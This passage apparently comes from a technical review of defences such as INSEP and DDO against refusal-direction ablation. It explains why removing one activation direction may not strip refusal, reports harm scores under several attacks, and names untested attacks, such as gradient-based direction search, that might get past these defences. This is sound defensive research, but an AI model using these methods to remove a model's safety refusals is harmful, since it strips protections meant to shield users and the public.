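| INSEP | Whitened | 0.999 | 0.036 |

A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without affecting refusal. Suppose the later layers refuse whenever a score wᵀh passes a threshold. Removing the component of the activation h along a unit vector v lowers that score by (wᵀv)(vᵀh), which is zero if v is perpendicular to w. For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0, 0, 1), and suppose the third entry of h is 2 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one. That entry would identify harmful prompts without error, but setting it to zero would change no refusals.

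Harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways that don't control refusal, such as topic and vocabulary. In the undefended model, the whitened direction already separates them at the first layer, before the model could have done much of the computation that determines refusal, so the direction probably reflects the content of the prompt.

INSEP shortens the difference in means by a factor of about 5 to 11, depending on depth, but estimates from separate sets of prompts still have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, compared with 0.99 before training. An attacker can therefore still find a fairly consistent direction, and the shorter length doesn't matter because ablation uses only the unit vector. INSEP seems to work because that direction no longer has much effect on refusal, and not simply because the estimate has become noise.

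The result also doesn't depend heavily on the attacker's choice of prompts. When the researchers estimated the direction from a different set of prompts, AUC rose to 0.65, but removing the direction gave a harm score of 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model.

### Attackers still to test

INSEP trains on activations at the last token of the prompt, and the main attacks read the same position. When the attacker could also use the four positions before it, the highest harm score on Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.328 across three of the weight edits, more than twice INSEP's 0.146 under the main attacks but well below the undefended model's 0.795. Training on all five positions lowered the score to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150. Harmful fine-tuning still defeats INSEP and the other defences in the benchmark.

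No one has published a direct comparison of INSEP and DDO. Brugere and colleagues finished their tests before DDO appeared, and nobody has reported running the eight rounds of re-estimation on INSEP. The self-organising-map attack removes several directions at once and is the most harmful attack on four of the eight INSEP models, though its average harm is only 0.113. Another published attack, which the benchmark doesn't include, matches both the means and the covariances of harmful and harmless activations, so it uses information that a difference in means discards.

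The most important missing test is to optimise a direction on the defended model with gradient descent, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended models. This search doesn't depend on a difference between average activations, so a decoy or a shrunken difference might not protect against it. Brugere and colleagues say they did not test this, and Muhamed and colleagues did not test any estimator that uses gradients.

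DDO looks particularly exposed to a gradient search, because it freezes the original weights and leaves the refusal mechanism mostly intact. If the old refusal direction still works on the defended model, the search has a good chance of finding it. INSEP retrains the model, so there may be no single direction left that controls refusal, but its tests rule out only the directions that were tried. Merchan and colleagues have already run this kind of search on a ReFAT version of Llama-3.2-1B. Running it on an INSEP version of that model would show whether INSEP makes refusal harder to remove or only harder to locate by averaging activations.
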